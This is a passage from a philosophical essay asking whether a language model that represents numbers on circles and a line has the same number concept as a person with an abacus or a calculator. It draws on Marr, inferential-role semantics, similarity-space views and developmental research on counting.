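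The table applies these levels to 36 + 59. The abacus is Japanese, with one bead worth five and four beads worth one on each rod.

| | Pocket calculator | Person with an abacus | Language model (GPT-J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | the sum | the sum | the sum |
| Code for 36 | 0011 0110 (one group of four for each digit) | three ones on the tens rod, a five and a one on the units rod | positions on four circles and a line |
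| Dealing with 6 + 9 | gets 1111 (15), which is over 9, so it adds 0110 to get 5 and a carry | removes 1 from the units rod and adds 1 to the tens rod | no separate step, because the angles already run past the next ten |
| Physical parts | transistors | beads, fingers and a brain | computer chips |

The three systems match only in the first row. If having a number concept depends only on what a system computes, they can share the concept even though their codes differ, so the third premise is false.

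The choice of code still matters because, as Marr pointed out, every code makes some information easy to use and other information hard to recover. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal, and powers of 2 in binary. Similarly, circles of period 2, 5 and 10 make a number's parity and last digit easy to read, while a compressed line makes ratios easy to read. These differences affect how fast a system is and which mistakes it makes, but they don't establish that the systems are thinking about different things.

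Marr's levels make a poor test for concepts, though, because by that test the calculator would have a concept of number. Marr meant them to sort explanations of how a device works. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) also stress that his top level includes why a device computes what it does, which means looking at its environment. On that reading, the three systems already differ at the top level. The abacus user may be adding up a bill, the calculator adds because engineers built it for people who need to add, and the model adds because it was trained to predict text, including text with sums.

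Marr's account of why a cash register adds also contains a gap that matters for circles. He listed four conditions that shopping imposes:

- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order of the goods doesn't affect the total.
- Paying for the goods in two piles doesn't affect it either.
- Returning an item cancels its price.

He held that these four conditions define addition, but a cash register that rolls over from 99 to 0 also satisfies them, even though it adds 36 and 64 to get 0. Something else has to rule out numbers that wrap around, and representing numbers on circles does not do so by itself.

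### Concepts as patterns of inference

According to inferential-role semantics, the part a concept plays in reasoning determines which concept it is. To have the concept "and", for example, is to be ready to infer P from "P and Q", and to infer "P and Q" from P and Q separately. On this view, the code a system uses for numbers makes no difference to which concept it has, as long as it draws the right inferences.

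The inferential account of content is controversial for concepts such as "dog". Atomists instead think that "dog" gets its content from a connection with dogs in the world. But according to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020), even atomists tend to accept an inferential account of logical concepts, and mathematical concepts may be another plausible case. Number is therefore among the best candidates for a concept that doesn't depend on its code.

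Someone with the concept of 95 should be able to infer that it is one more than 94, that it is greater than 59, and that 95 people can't each have one of 94 seats. The abacus user can make all these inferences. The calculator can subtract 94 from 95, but it doesn't represent people or seats. A language model can usually answer questions about all three correctly.

On this view, inconsistent inferences are stronger evidence that a model lacks the human concept of number than its use of circles to represent numbers. Small models make mistakes when one number is in scientific notation, and some choose a number with similar digits over one that is closer in value. A person who treated 580 and 5.8 × 10² as unrelated numbers would seem not to understand one of the notations, and the same could be true of the model.

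The usual difficulty with inferential roles is deciding which inferences help define a concept. One person may know that 95 is a multiple of 19 while another has never considered it, so if every inference counts, hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else. Counting only some inferences requires a principled way to choose them. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that this would require a line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and that no such line exists. The problem is less severe for numbers than for most concepts, because a few axioms determine how zero, the next number and addition behave, and those axioms are natural candidates for the inferences that define the concept.

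### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland identified concepts with positions in a space where nearby positions have similar content. In his simplified example, each face has a position in a space with three dimensions, one for each feature that makes faces look alike, though he thought the real space probably had at least twenty. This view comes closest to supporting the third premise. If the concept of 47 is partly defined by which numbers lie near it, then a system that puts 57 nearest to 47 has a different concept of 47 from one that puts 48 nearest.

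In 1992, Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could compare positions in two spaces with different dimensions. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that the dimensions don't need to match. Their method correlates the distances between items in one network with those in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the same idea, under the name representational similarity analysis, for relating brain recordings to computational models.

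Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the same measurements of light in different codes, as if they belonged to species with different eyes. One code used decimal values, one used binary digits, and one spread each value over five units. The distances between the networks' internal representations of the samples correlated at more than 0.8 across these three codes. The number of internal units also made little difference, and the average correlation among networks with three to ten units was 0.93.

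The three codes were already similar, which makes the result less impressive. Distances between the inputs correlated at nearly 1 for two of the codes, and at about 0.6 between the binary code and each of the others. A fourth code, which numbered the samples in order, was almost unrelated to the rest. Networks trained on it matched the others less closely, and in a second experiment the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason for the drop.

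We can compare the codes in the three adding systems with the same method. The table gives the correlations between distances for the digits 0 to 9, with each binary digit and each bead treated as 0 or 1. The circle has a period of 10. The table also includes the evenly spaced line for comparison.

| | Abacus rod | Circle | Evenly spaced line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator digit | −0.13 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
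| Abacus rod | | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Circle | | | 0.53 |

In the calculator, 7 and 8 are as far apart as two digits can be, because 0111 and 1000 differ in every position. On the abacus, the same is true of 4 and 5, which differ in all five beads. On the circle, both pairs are neighbours. All three codes support correct addition, but they barely agree on which digits are close together. Laakso and Cottrell's networks probably agreed because sorting colours into groups pushes the members of each group together, and addition doesn't impose a comparable pattern.

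The comparison with an abacus leaves out a lot. A language model also represents numbers on a line and on other circles. And if similarity structure determines a concept, the relevant structure is in the abacus user's head, not in the beads they look at.

Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded by the distance method. They replied that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the states of a network, not what those states mean. Suppose two people place rocks at the same point on scales of hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also has a scale for how alive something is, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. They agree on every scale they share, yet it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock. Similarly, if a person and a model put 47 at the same point on a number line, and the model also puts it on several circles, we can't tell from the match on the line whether the circles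 change the concept.

They also pointed out that a state's function depends on what it is connected to. A pattern of activity that triggers flight in a small brain might do something else, or nothing, when the same neurons are part of a larger brain. Likewise, an LSTM's embeddings can have a strong wave of period 10 even though a probe can't read the last digit from them, and a clear number line in a model's late layers may have little effect on its answers. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly say that representational similarity analysis can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism when they compare complex systems.

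This reply also weakens the argument for alien concepts. If similar internal states can differ in meaning, the claim that different internal states must differ in meaning needs a separate argument. Fodor and Lepore note that things built differently can belong to the same functional kind. Jets and diesels, for example, are both engines.

Their broader objection is that similar content can't replace identical content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a sentence that is true of one needn't be true of the other. The objection is especially strong for exact numbers. On a number line, 94 is about as similar to 95 as a whole number can be, yet 36 + 59 = 94 is false, and paying £94 doesn't settle a £95 debt. Similarity also depends on which features are compared, which fits the finding that both people and models change their ratings of number similarity when the instructions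 change.

Similarity structure is therefore useful evidence about how a system is likely to make mistakes, but it seems too coarse to determine which number the system is representing.

### Are written digits a helix too?

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that language models use circles to add because this makes them more accurate, much as people use decimal digits instead of slide rules. They also describe decimal digits as a generalised helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. If so, people already use this supposedly alien kind of code when they write numbers in decimal.

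The comparison with slide rules is slightly off, because an ordinary slide rule has logarithmic scales and multiplies. Adding would take two rulers with evenly spaced marks. But the comparison is right about accuracy, since reading a length is always slightly imprecise, whereas even the last digit of a written number is exact.

The remark is also right that decimal notation repeats. The last digit returns to 0 every ten numbers, and the last two digits return to 00 every hundred. An abacus does the same, since each rod runs through ten positions and starts again. People nearly always use a periodic system like these when they calculate exactly.

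However, a code can repeat every ten numbers without placing them on a circle. On a circle of period 10, 9 is next to 0, but the written digits have no such relation. Laakso and Cottrell's fourth code shows this because it was a decimal numeral. It gave the network the three digits of a sample's number as values between 0 and 0.9, so sample 459 became 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Sample 458 was 0.1 away, but sample 460 was about nine times as far because its last digit had fallen from 0.9 to 0. On a generalised helix, 459 would be equally far from both. The numeral has the same periods as the helix but not its geometry, and going from 459 to 460 requires carrying a 1 to the tens digit, which the helix's circles don't need.

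Written numbers can be extended indefinitely, because a person who runs out of digits can add another on the left and keep using the same rules. The fitted helix has four fixed periods and stops at 99, so it can't show whether a model has a general rule for adding circles with longer periods as numbers grow.

A written numeral is also outside the head and has no effect until someone reads it. Patching showed that later layers of the model use the helix to produce the sum. The closest thing in a person is whatever internal code the digits produce once the person has read them. In comparison tasks, people treat each digit as an ordered size, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends, which resembles the colour networks' numeral code more than a circle. So the remark shows that people rely on a periodic notation, but not that they have a periodic mental code, and it doesn't refute the second premise.

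### What a number concept might require

The argument from codes fails as it stands, because none of these views of concepts solidly supports its third premise. Its conclusion could still be true for another reason. Psychologists who study how children learn numbers look for abilities that have little to do with the code, and a language model might lack some of them.

One requirement is cardinality, the knowledge that a number word refers to how many things are in a set. In a common test, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys. Many children who can count aloud to ten hand over one toy when asked for one but grab a handful when asked for any larger number, so reciting the words isn't enough. An abacus user passes this test easily, but a calculator has no way to take it.

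The equivalent for a language model would be to ask how many items a list contains, or to ask for a list of exactly 23 items. Long or unusual lists would be most informative, because the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases such as "the seven days of the week". Hu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, since their sentences covered quantities (such as 3 apples) as well as arithmetic and order. In Qwen2.5-Math, the vectors for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions, with an overlap below 0.2 for most pairs of tasks. But a linear transformation could usually align one task's vectors with another's, giving correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90, so the model seems to relate 3 apples to the 3 of arithmetic. However, this method tends to find high correlations in small samples, and each task had only five sentences per number. A sentence about 3 apples also already contains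 the numeral, so the model doesn't have to work out how many apples there are.

Another requirement is the successor principle, that every number has a next number exactly one larger. *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (Carey, 2008) defends an account in which children build up to this principle by learning what the first few number words mean, then noticing that each word in the counting list stands for a set with one more thing in it than the set for the word before.

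Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, doubt that infants' early abilities with quantity lead to the natural numbers in this way. They had argued earlier that what a child knows about the first few number words would equally fit a number system that wraps around, so the child can't infer from it that numbers go on for ever. They think a concept of natural number requires at least an implicit grasp of the principles of arithmetic. Carey replies that the choice between building up from small sets and starting from general principles is a false one, and that her critics misunderstand what counts as a precursor. The two sides may partly be discussing different things, since a child could have a concept of seven without having a general concept of natural number.

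Circles provide something close to a child's supposed wrap-around system. In one respect, they suit the successor principle better than a compressed line does, because going from any number to the next is always the same turn. On a logarithmic line, the step shrinks from 0.69 between 1 and 2 to 0.02 between 47 and 48. But circles break the rule that counting never returns to its starting point. On the circle of period 100, one more step from 99 leads back to 0, and only the line in the helix prevents this.

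A direct test would be to find the change in a model's hidden state that turns 47 into 48, apply it to other numbers, and check whether the model then behaves as if each had gone up by one. The most important cases would be 99 and 999, where the circles start again. Kantamneni and Tegmark provided partial evidence when they found that the circle of period 100 seems continuous, but they did not test whether the pattern continues past 99. Hu and colleagues included sentences about the next number, but a model could complete those from memory of the counting sequence.

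A model's statement that numbers never end is also weak evidence, because the model could have learned the sentence from text. An abacus user who runs out of rods knows that another rod would continue the same pattern, whereas an eight-digit calculator stops at 99,999,999. The question is whether a language model resembles the abacus user or the calculator when it reaches numbers much longer than those it was trained on.

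Carey and others also tie number concepts to sets of things that people keep track of and count. Carey and Barner argue in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* that children's integer concepts depend first on representations of small sets, not on the approximate number system. If they are right, the compressed number line isn't the foundation of the concept in people either, and whether a model has one matters less than the argument from codes assumes.

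In *Set representations required*, Halberda and Feigenson (2008) describe three steps a learner would need to take. The learner first represents a particular set of two things while keeping track of each, then forms the general idea of any set of two, and finally puts sets of one, two and three in order. There is evidence that infants take the first step. At the time, Halberda and Feigenson knew of no evidence that infants take the second, but they saw no reason why infants couldn't.

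Even if children acquire the concept of number through this history, having the concept may not require it. A language model trained on text didn't start with toys or fruit, but its training data included things it could count, such as words, commas and items in a list. Most studies of its circular and linear number codes have used numerals already in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about whether those codes are connected to counting.

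Activation patching could test that connection. An experimenter could have a model read a list of seven items with no numeral in it, copy the hidden state from the end of the list, and paste it over the 4 in 4 + 5. If the answer changed from 9 to 12, the model would be using the same code for counted sets and written numerals. If the answer didn't change, the model might still store the two in different directions, as Hu and colleagues found for its other tasks. The experimenter would have to look for a transformation between them before concluding that they were unconnected.
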